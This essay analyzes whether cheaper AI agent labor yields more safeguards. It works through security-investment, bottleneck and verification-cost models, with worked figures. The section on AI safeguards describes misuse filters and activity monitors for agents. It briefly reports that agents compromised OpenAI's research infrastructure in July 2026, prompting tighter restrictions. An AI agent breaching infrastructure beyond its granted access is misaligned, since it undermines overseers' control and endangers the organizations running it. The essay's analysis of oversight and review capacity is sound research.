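# Does Cheap AI Engineering Labor Lead to More Safety Infrastructure?

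## What is safety infrastructure, and which part of making it has become cheap?

Safety infrastructure is the set of safeguards that an organization or a software project runs continuously. A safeguard is any tool, rule or process that makes a harmful failure or attack less likely or less damaging. Programmers have built safeguards for decades, but one reason there were few of them was that skilled people had to write them by hand. AI agents now do a growing share of that writing. An agent is a program built on a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Whether organizations end up better protected depends partly on how much of the work of making safeguards is writing them.

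### Safeguards in ordinary software and in AI development

Much ordinary safety infrastructure exists to find or contain vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Somebody first has to write a fuzzing harness, a short piece of code that passes the inputs to one function, and a large project may need dozens of them. A dependency scanner compares a program's outside packages with public lists of known vulnerabilities and reports any matches.

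Fine-grained permission rules limit the damage from flaws that other safeguards miss. SELinux, a security system in the Linux operating system, labels every running program and every file, and blocks any access that its policy doesn't explicitly allow. An attacker who takes over a web server can then reach only what the policy allows the server to access.

AI developers use all of these and have added some of their own. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help plan a cyberattack. A misuse filter, often a smaller model, reads requests and answers and blocks the forbidden ones. An activity monitor checks the record of an agent's commands and flags suspicious behavior. Developers also set access rules. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that supplied isolated computing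 environments for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Such measures take time and computing power. The safety tax is the usual name for the extra cost or lost performance of developing a safe AI system instead of a less safe one.

### Five stages, and the hours that an agent takes over

To make a safeguard, somebody first has to write a specification, which states what a system must and must not do so that people or programs can check the system against it. The next stage is building, which means writing and configuring the code or rules. The safeguard then has to be reviewed, deployed on the live system, and maintained for as long as the system runs. Review means judging whether a finding, fix or safeguard is correct and whether to accept it. The build cost covers only the building stage.

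Some parts of a permission policy are easy to specify. For example, a payment service that charges customers' cards for an online shop needs its own signing key, a connection to the card processor and the right to add lines to the ledger. It is harder to decide whether the nightly refund job should be able to alter old ledger lines, or whether the service should be able to read the customer-support database. An agent can draft a list of permissions from the code and logs in minutes, but the draft will describe what the service does today. If a programmer in a hurry once gave the service access to the support database, the draft will list that access as if it were a requirement. Removing it takes someone who knows the business, and probably a conversation with the finance department.

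Building the policy by hand is tedious. An engineer writes the rules, labels the files, runs the service in a mode that logs forbidden accesses without blocking them, reads the log, adds the missing rules and runs the service again. The engineer then writes tests that attempt forbidden actions and confirm that the system blocks them. An agent is well suited to this work because every step gives quick feedback.

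The reviewer has to check whether the policy is too tight or too loose. If it is too tight, it blocks payments, which tests catch easily and everybody notices within minutes. Excess permissions cause no visible problem until somebody breaks in, and they are usually found only when a person checks the rules against the specification. In an open-source project, that person is a maintainer, someone who decides which changes enter the project, often as a volunteer. For a safeguard that produces findings, such as a scanner, review also includes triage, which means sorting reported flaws into real, false, duplicate, urgent and unimportant ones.

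To deploy the policy, the firm switches it from logging to blocking, first on one server and then on the others. An agent can make the change and watch the error rate, while a person decides whether to go ahead. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a similar division of work at the AI developer Anthropic, whose model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Maintenance repeats the cycle on a smaller scale. When a new feature needs access that the old policy forbids, an agent notices the refusals and writes a rule, and a person has to decide whether the requests come from the feature or from an intruder.

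With invented but plausible numbers, the first year might look like this:

| Stage | Human hours, by hand | Human hours, with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 10 | 8 |
| Building | 40 | 4 |
| Reviewing | 10 | 10 |
| Deploying | 6 | 6 |
| Maintaining | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 40 |

Building takes nine-tenths less human labor, and total hours fall by a little over half. Review takes as long as before, so its share of the work rises from a ninth to a quarter. The split is different for other safeguards. Nearly all the work on a fuzzing harness is building, whereas people can argue at length about what a misuse filter should forbid.

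### What agent labor costs and how often it succeeds

AI agents also cost money to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. They found that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later.

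The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the figure applies to software engineering only by analogy. It also varies, from 7- to 10-fold a year on the games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, and the decline slows the longer a given level of performance has been available. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact. Still, the numbers are for a fixed level of performance, which suits the payment service fairly well because writing a permission policy is a job of roughly constant difficulty. Once one model can do it, cheaper models should soon be able to as well.

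The prices buyers pay have changed differently. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices across 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half, but that estimate changed considerably when Zhu excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test material may have leaked into a model's training data. The price per completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering, used more tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for), and token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

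The two studies most likely differ because Roodman and Bye track the best deal available at each date, while many buyers move to newer models that do more and use more computation. A firm that wants one permission policy can take that deal, but one that gives every job to the newest model may save nothing per task.

OpenAI's own AI bills have not shrunk. In mid-August 2026, its median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October the figure was $2,400, and $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Heavier use, more expensive models and changes in how the agents work may all have contributed. The researchers evidently value this labor. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40 percent of the team's headcount for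 three months of access to frontier agents.

Use of coding agents has spread well beyond the AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who asked for at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, though this counts requests whether or not Codex completed them.

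The best evidence on that point comes from OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

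Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers to users. The measure counts only work done without help, so some of the other tasks may have succeeded once a person stepped in. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, therefore goes too far in treating the 25 percent success rate as a 75 percent failure rate.

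This contrast suggests that agents may be better at operating some safeguards than at integrating them into a live system. Watching a training run for problems is a kind of safety monitoring, whereas a misuse filter has to work inside the serving code. However, OpenAI did not measure safeguards as a separate category.

The September report also sorted agents' output by phase of research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Planning takes few words, so its small share of the text is weak evidence that agents do little of it, but OpenAI also wrote that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In maintenance, agents had become good enough at troubleshooting that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers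 with broken experiments. However, when Epoch AI tried six models in November, including the strongest available, on real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

### Money spent, safeguards built, protection achieved

Cheaper labor can change three things that are easily confused: how much an organization spends on safety, how many safeguards it builds, and how much protection it gets. Protection means fewer or less damaging failures and attacks than the organization would otherwise have suffered. Invoices show the spending and a code repository shows the safeguards, but nobody can directly observe the attacks that would have succeeded without the safeguards.

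Suppose a firm writes ten scanners at $10,000 each and pays an outside team $40,000 for a yearly inspection. The next year, a scanner costs $1,000. The firm adds thirty, nearly all for its website, because websites are easy to scan. Because it now has forty scanners, it cancels the inspection. Its spending has dropped from $140,000 to $30,000 and it has four times as many scanners, but only the inspection covered the payroll system, so nothing now checks payroll. The firm would have been safer if it had kept the inspection and added only two scanners, both for payroll, even though it would have spent more ($42,000) and built far less.

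### Two expectations

Many people expect cheap labor to make neglected safeguards affordable. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this argument to formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in one small operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of writing such a proof, so developers skip it. If agents make proofs far cheaper, writing one can cost less than the expected bugs. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) extends the idea to AI safety, where methods that once needed an impractical amount of labor may become usable. One example is assessing how each possible update to a model would affect its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend,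 before choosing one.

The rival expectation is that when building becomes cheap, judgment and review become the bottleneck, the stage whose limited capacity sets the output of the whole process. OpenAI's September report predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. A small example from mathematics shows that someone still has to find the mistakes in AI-produced work. OpenAI released a batch of AI-produced results on October 6, 2026, and the next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

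The same writers often hold both views. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing the proof to writing the specification, because a program can be proven to have properties that nobody cared about. Forethought notes that the main obstacle to adopting some applications lies outside AI.

Whether cheaper engineering labor leads to a missing safeguard being built depends on why it was missing. An AI agent can build a fuzzing harness that a project lacked because nobody had a free week. But if the payment service had no permission policy because nobody had decided what it may access, someone still has to make that decision, however cheap the policy is to write. Sometimes the developer had little reason to build the safeguard because the losses fall on customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A lower build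 cost leaves those losses with the customers, though it may make the safeguard cheap enough that a developer with only a weak reason to build it does so anyway.

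## How much more protection should a firm buy when its price falls?

A firm that weighs costs against benefits should keep adding safeguards as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. When safeguards get cheaper, more of them pass that test. How many more the firm should buy depends on how fast the benefit of each further safeguard shrinks. Much of the economic work on that question starts from the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002).

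### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model describes a firm deciding how much to spend protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack would succeed if the firm added no new security. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. Suppose a breach would cost an online shop $1 million, the chance of an attack is 40 percent, and half of all attacks would succeed. Then L is $400,000, v is 0.5, and the expected loss without new security is vL, or $200,000.

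Spending z dollars on security lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar helps, that each helps less than the one before, and that no finite sum removes the risk entirely. The expected net benefit of the spending is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

and the firm should stop where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

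Gordon and Loeb calculated the best level of spending for two families of breach functions. The first is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α (above zero) and β (at least 1) measure how productive the spending is. The second is S = v^(αz + 1). In both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL, and it is often much lower. In the first family with β = 1, it cannot exceed 25 percent. For the online shop, with β = 1 and α = 0.00001, it is $41,421, or about 21 percent of the expected loss.

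Gordon and Loeb derived this limit for a firm that already has some security in place, so that a little more money always buys a little more protection. If the firm first has to pay a fixed cost, its total spending can exceed the 37 percent limit, and a large enough fixed cost makes any spending pointless. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm cares only about average losses, and excluded catastrophes and the protection of national assets, so the limit can't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing the worst AI accidents.

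Even for ordinary losses, the 37 percent rule does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed breach functions that meet all the original assumptions but for which a firm should spend close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition raised the figure to nearly 100 percent. In these examples, the last dollars remove a growing share of the remaining risk. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), other researchers have proved that the rule holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

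Formal proofs probably don't meet that condition, because half a proof protects very little. If a complete proof would prevent an entire expected loss of $200,000, it is worth buying at $199,000. So Kleppmann could compare the full cost of a proof with the full expected cost of the bugs.

### What a lower price does

Gordon and Loeb measure security in dollars, so a unit of it always costs one dollar. To see the effect of cheaper labor, let z instead count units of safeguards, where a unit is a fixed amount of safeguard work, and let p be the price of a unit. Write K for the expected loss vL, and use the simple breach function v/(z + 1). The firm wants the smallest possible sum of remaining expected loss and spending:

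K/(z + 1) + pz

At the margin, extra safeguards prevent K/(z + 1)² of loss per unit. Setting this equal to the price gives

z = √(K/p) − 1

as long as K exceeds p. If K is below p, even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the firm buys nothing. When the firm buys the best amount, its remaining expected loss is √(Kp) and its spending is √(Kp) − p. For a system with K = 100 (in thousands of dollars, say), the results are:

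| Price per unit | Units of safeguards | Spending | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the price falls from 1 to 0.1, the firm buys more than three times as many safeguards and cuts its expected loss by about two-thirds, while spending a third as much. Someone who looked only at the security budget would wrongly conclude that the firm cared less about security.

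Small systems respond differently because they may not be worth protecting until the price falls. If K is 0.5, the firm buys nothing at a price of 1. At a price of 0.1, it buys 1.2 units, spends 0.12 and cuts its expected loss from 0.5 to 0.22. An organization with thousands of minor internal tools, all left unprotected at the old price, could therefore add safeguards and spend more on them in total.

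As the price p falls, spending on a system rises until p reaches K/4, then declines. At its peak, spending equals a quarter of the expected loss. This is Gordon and Loeb's 25 percent limit in another form, since a higher α in their model has the same effect as a lower price. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extended the Gordon-Loeb model to a much more productive security technology, such as big-data analytics, and concluded that the best level of spending would fall for the same level of protection. With an explicit price, spending falls only for safeguards that were already cheap relative to the loss, and even then the firm would use part of the saving to buy more protection.

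The price in the formula covers all five stages of making a safeguard, so it falls by less than the build cost does. For the payment service's permission policy, total hours fell only from 90 to 40. If p falls proportionally, from 1 to 0.44, the firm with K = 100 buys 14 units of protection instead of 9, well short of 30.6, and its expected loss falls from 10 to 6.7.

The results also depend on the breach function, and Willemson points out that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families matches a real case. In their second family, with v = 0.5 and α = 1, each unit halves the remaining risk. If K = 100, a price fall from 1 to 0.1 raises purchases only from 6.1 units to 9.4 but cuts expected loss tenfold, from 1.4 to 0.14, so a count of safeguards would badly understate the improvement.

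In the second family, a firm should also leave some systems alone, either because they are already very secure or because they are so exposed that moderate spending barely helps. For a potential loss of $400,000 and α = 0.00001, Gordon and Loeb calculated that spending pays only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Making security ten times cheaper widens that range to roughly 0.005 to 0.97, so it may become worth defending old, very vulnerable systems that their owners had reasonably left unprotected.

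Fixed costs can prevent this. When the price falls to 0.1, protecting the small system with K = 0.5 gains the firm only 0.15 after paying for the safeguards. If the firm must first spend 0.2 working out what the system may access, it should still leave the system unprotected.

### When other people bear the loss

These calculations assume that the firm bears the whole loss. If it bears only a quarter and its customers bear the rest, it will act as if K were 25 instead of 100. At a price of 1, it buys 4 units when 9 would be best for the firm and its customers combined, and the total expected loss is 20 instead of 10. At a price of 0.1, it buys 14.8 units instead of 30.6, and the total expected loss is 6.3 instead of 3.2.

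A firm that bears a share s of the loss leaves 1/√s times the socially optimal expected loss, whatever the price, as long as it still buys safeguards. With a share of one quarter, it leaves twice the optimal loss. If each unit of safeguards halves the remaining risk, the factor is 1/s, or four for the same share. Customers still gain a lot from the lower price, since 6.3 is less than even a fully responsible firm would have left them with at the old price. A lower price alone does not close the gap, but charging the firm for the full loss would, as would a subsidy of three-quarters of the price. Gordon and Loeb left externalities out of their original model, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later extension that includes them.

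Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. Cheaper safeguards would probably have done little for a bank that had no reason to choose the right ones.

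A price fall can sometimes make up for a weak incentive, though. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computers, but hardly $1 for software that stops criminals from using them to attack Amazon or Microsoft. If the price of the second kind drops from $50 to 50 cents, even users with little motivation may install it. In the formula, a firm that bears a share s of the loss starts buying once the price falls below sK.

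Software vendors have another reason to delay security work. In many software markets, an early product attracts users and outside developers, who then find it hard to switch. Anderson considers it rational for vendors in these markets to ship first and fix problems later. Agents can shorten the delay that security work causes. But strict access controls also make work harder for the outside developers the vendor wants to attract, even when the controls are cheap to build.

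Buyers often cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they will not pay extra for security. The usual remedy is outside certification. Anderson objects that vendors who choose and pay their own evaluators have a reason to look for lenient ones. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Cheap AI labor may make this problem worse, because an agent can write the paperwork for an evaluation as easily as it can write the safeguard.

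### When protection depends on several organizations

Often no single firm controls how secure a system is. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which the efforts of several parties can combine:

- **Total effort:** reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when several companies test the same open-source library.
- **Weakest link:** it depends on the smallest effort, as when a dozen suppliers hold passwords to one network.
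- **Best shot:** it depends on the largest single effort, as when several teams write a fix for the same flaw and everyone adopts the best one.

In the total-effort case, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others rely on it. That party does too little because it ignores what the others gain. Suppose a hundred companies face the same loss from flaws in a shared library, and testing reduces the loss according to the formula above. Together they do only as much testing as one of them would do alone, and their expected loss is ten times the socially optimal level. If testing becomes cheaper, they do more, but their expected loss is still ten times the new optimum. Varian finds the same free riding in the best-shot case.

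With a weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of protection for everybody, since nobody gains from exceeding it. For example, suppose two firms share a network, and their expected losses from a breach without safeguards are 100 for firm A and 4 for firm B. If safeguards cost 1 per unit, B buys one unit. A would buy nine if B did the same, but instead it also buys one, which leaves it with an expected loss of 50. If the price falls to 0.1 for both firms, each buys 5.3 units and A's expected loss falls to 16. If the price falls only for A, B still buys one unit and neither firm is safer.

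Varian shows that identical firms would choose the socially best effort in the weakest-link case. Effort falls short because firms differ, and AI agents could widen those differences if careful firms adopt the agents first. When firms' costs vary, adding more firms makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a new firm may be able to do the work cheaply. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a new firm may find the work expensive.

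The legal remedies also differ. In the total-effort case, Varian would have whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for the other parties' losses. The weakest-link case calls for a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall short of it. Courts or regulators should set that standard at the socially best level of effort, and keep raising it as safeguards become cheaper and that level rises. Otherwise, firms could comply with a standard set when safeguards were expensive.

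### Cheap labor also adds things to protect

So far K has stayed the same while the price fell. But the agents that write safeguards also write the software that needs them. By early 2026, AI generated about half of the new code at Google, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The same paper says that AI systems often write insecure code and that AI-written configurations and security policies can allow too much access. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) also warns that software written today may not withstand attacks that use next year's models.

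The remaining expected loss is √(Kp), so a tenfold rise in K cancels out a tenfold fall in p. A firm that started with K = 100 and a price of 1 would then buy 99 units instead of 9, spend slightly more than before, and still have an expected loss of 10. Even this result assumes that each safeguard covers all of the new software, as a scanner for the whole code base might. If the growth comes as ten separate systems that each need their own permission policy, total expected loss rises from 10 to 32. The tenfold growth is only an illustration, and plenty of new code handles nothing worth stealing.

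Firms also create exposure by putting AI to work. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. More capable AI is more productive, but in this model firms get the benefit by giving it wider access to data and more authority to act, so a break-in does more damage. Let A be the amount of AI deployed, θ its capability and λ the severity of a breach. The best amount of defense is

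d = A(√(λθ) − 1)

when λθ exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. Defense should grow in proportion to deployment, and each unit of deployment needs more defense as the AI becomes more capable or a breach more costly. Choi illustrates the model with λ = 2 for healthcare and a value of 2 for μ, which measures how ready an organization is to make productive use of AI. With those values, raising capability from 2 to 8 triples the best level of deployment, from 1 to 3, and raises the defense it needs from 1 to 9.

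Choi keeps the price of defense at one. If the price is q, the best level of deployment becomes θ + μ + q − 2√(λθq), and the best amount of defense becomes A(√(λθ/q) − 1). For the healthcare firm with capability 2, cutting q from 1 to 0.1 has these effects:

| | Price of defense 1 | Price of defense 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI deployed | 1 | 2.8 |
| Units of defense | 1 | 15.1 |
| Spending on defense | 1 | 1.5 |
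| Expected loss | 2 | 1.8 |

The healthcare firm buys fifteen times as much defense, but its expected loss falls by only a tenth because it deploys AI more widely once the AI is safer. Its profit rises a great deal, so the firm is better off. With Choi's value for retail (λ = 0.71), expected loss falls by about 60 percent. The retailer was already deploying about two-thirds of the AI it would use without risk, compared with a quarter for the healthcare firm, so it had less room to expand.

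Choi's argument applies to firms whose access controls lag behind their AI, which survey evidence suggests is common. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22 percent applied access-control frameworks consistently. A firm that limits each agent to what its task requires weakens the link between capability and damage. AI agents can help write those limits, so the cheap labor that increases exposure could also reduce λ. Choi acknowledges leaving this possibility out of the model. Choi also finds that when breaches harm outsiders as well, firms tend to deploy more AI than is best for society.

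### Attackers and reviewers

Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attack as fixed, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) emphasizes that attackers adjust to what defenders do. Models that include this response reach different results: in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), more defense gives attackers more reason to invest in AI, while in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), enough defense deters them. The Gordon-Loeb model also leaves out competition between AI developers, who may fall behind a rival if they spend time on safeguards.

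The formula also assumes that a firm can buy as many units as it likes at the same price. At a price of 0.1, the firm with K = 100 wants 30.6 units. If someone has to review every unit and the firm's reviewers have time for only 15, the firm can buy only 15, and its expected loss is 6.25 instead of 3.2. Making units cheaper to build would then reduce the firm's bill, but its expected loss would stay at 6.25 until it found more reviewers or reviewed faster.

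## What happens to output when building is cheap and review is not?

Suppose a safeguard takes 40 hours to build and 10 to review, and a team has 400 building hours and 100 reviewing hours a week. It finishes 10 safeguards a week, and everyone is fully busy. Then AI agents cut the building time to 4 hours. The builders could now build 100 safeguards a week, but the reviewers can still review only 10. If the builders can't review, output stays at 10 and 360 of their hours go unused. If anyone can do either job, the team has 500 hours for safeguards that take 14 hours each, and it finishes about 36 a week.

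Most teams probably fall somewhere between these cases. Let e be the number of reviewer hours that one hour of reviewing by a builder replaces. A team that finishes N safeguards leaves its builders 400 − 4N hours for review, so

10N = 100 + e(400 − 4N)

and therefore N = (100 + 400e)/(10 + 4e).

| Reviewer hours replaced by one builder hour (e) | Safeguards finished per week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
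| 0.25 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 36 |

Having builders do reviews raises output by about 80 percent even if they need four hours to do one hour's worth of reviewing. Someone who has written permission policies by hand for years can probably judge one well, but a contractor who doesn't know what the finance department needs probably can't. To finish 36 safeguards, the team must move 257 of its 400 building hours into review, and its managers may prefer to spend those hours on new product features.

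### Amdahl's law and the O-ring model

Building and review are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. Computer designers faced the same problem in machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in typical computing work were data-management housekeeping, which apparently had to run one step at a time. Designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two thirds. Housekeeping alone would then limit a machine to five to seven times its original speed, no matter how many processors worked on the rest.

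Amdahl's paper has no equations. The formula now known as Amdahl's law is

speedup = 1/(r + (1 − r)/k)

where r is the share of the time that stays as slow as before and k is how much faster the rest becomes. For the team, r is 0.2 and k is 10, so the speedup is 3.6. That matches the rise from 10 safeguards to 36, because the formula assumes that time saved on one step is available for the others. Free building would raise output only to 50.

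The law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A fuzzing harness might take 40 hours to build but only one to review. The same team used to finish 10 harnesses a week using a tenth of its reviewing time. When building takes a tenth as long, it finishes 100. Teams short of reviewers therefore have a reason to favor safeguards that need little review, whether or not they need those most.

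Amdahl's law is about speed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled quality, and named the theory after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value that is expected to survive that worker's task. With n tasks, capital k, and B for the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly with one unit of capital, expected output is

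E(y) = k^α (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) nB

Losses compound across the stages of making a safeguard, so one bad stage can ruin the work of all the others. If each of five stages preserves 95 percent of the safeguard's value, 77 percent survives. Perfect building would raise that to 81 percent. But if the extra work also made reviewers so hasty that their stage preserved only half the value, the total would fall to 43 percent, even with perfect building.

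Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef. If review works the same way, three hurried reviews from people who don't understand the payment system can't replace one from someone who does, and e is close to zero.

In a version of the model where the tasks follow one another, the most skilled workers take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands. Faster building weakens part of this argument, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a good safeguard now wastes 4 hours of building instead of 40. Accepting a bad safeguard still does as much harm as before, so it makes sense to reject doubtful work quickly and ask for another version.

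Automating one step can also improve the others. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the rest. An engineer who both builds and reviews could therefore review more carefully once AI does the building. This doesn't help a team whose reviewers never did any building.

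Data on software output fit a human bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, raised commits (recorded code changes) by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer et al. estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If we apply that elasticity and weight building by its 80 percent share of the original hours, ten times as much building effort would raise the team's output from 10 safeguards to about 17.

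This is a loose comparison, since human effort on GitHub includes deciding what to make and when to release it. Demand may also matter. Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. They compare two costs for every task. In the simpler version of their model, the cost to automate task i is

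c_A = i/K

where tasks with a higher i are harder and K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify the result is

c_H = wt/S

where w is the checker's wage, S is the stock of human experience and t is the feedback latency, the time it takes for the truth about a result to come out. For a compiler error that is milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, while verification depends on people, who learn slowly.

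Agents take over a task when automating it costs less than a human wage. People can afford to check it when verification costs less than a budget, B. These two thresholds divide all work into four zones, shown here with examples from security:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: a fuzzing harness | Runaway Risk Zone: access rules for an old system that nobody fully understands |
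| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: replacing the lock on a server room | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding which disasters a firm should prepare for |

An agent can be in the safe zone even if nobody understands how it works. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof without anyone knowing how the agent found it. The danger comes from the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use agents but no affordable way to check what the agents produce.

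Firms may still use agents there because unchecked work can be profitable. In the model, a firm chooses its checking budget to minimize

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s)L

C(B) is what the firm spends on checking, L is the amount of agent labor, s is the share that gets checked, τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, and ℓ is how much of the damage the firm has to pay for. As ℓ approaches zero, the firm's incentive to check anything also approaches zero.

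For example, suppose a review costs $1,000 and would prevent a 5 percent chance of a $50,000 failure, so it is worth $2,500 to everyone affected. If the firm would pay only a quarter of the damage, the review saves it $625, and skipping it is rational for the firm even though its customers are worse off. The firm would start reviewing if it bore 40 percent of the damage. This is the externality from the investment models, applied to checking. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools and precedents that others can use, which is another reason for firms to do too little of it.

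The last part of their argument concerns future reviewers. People gain experience by doing routine work or by practicing in simulations, and lose it at rate d. If T is time spent on routine work and P is time spent on practice, experience settles at

S = (T + P)/d

Suppose people gain all their experience from routine work. If agents take over half of that work and nobody practices in simulations instead, experience eventually halves and, at a given wage, checking costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. As evidence, they cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where firms mostly used AI to replace work. A loss of junior jobs is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't yet show a loss of competent reviewers. A loss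 of reviewers would take years to appear, so it can't explain much of the review shortage in 2026.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

Several results follow from the definitions. If wages are fixed, enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate. Firms can't verify a larger share of work than people can afford to check. Higher liability raises the optimal budget for checking, and more simulated practice increases experience.

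However, Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the starting budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that people do less routine work as agents spread. Their claim that the gap between what agents can do and what people can check is "structurally destined to widen" therefore depends on checking improving more slowly than agents do. Once agents can do every task, the gap can't widen further unless checking gets worse.

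The model's equation for experience also leaves out anything junior engineers learn from checking agents' work. If they do learn that way, the supply of reviewers could grow as routine work disappears. Catalini and colleagues do expect reviewers' corrections to become training data for the agents that will replace those reviewers.

In an extension that Catalini and colleagues describe as a sketch, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so a more experienced checker costs more per task. A decline in experience then makes checking cheaper, which is the opposite of the effect in the Missing Junior Loop. A shortage of experts could raise their pay and restore the original result, but the model doesn't determine wages.

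The formula for verification costs also multiplies the wage by the full time until the truth is known, on the assumption that the checker remains responsible until then. An unnecessary permission may go unnoticed for two years, until somebody breaks in. But a reviewer can catch most such permissions by reading the policy for 10 hours, and few firms would pay that reviewer for the full two years. This kind of checking is imperfect, but it costs much less than the formula implies.

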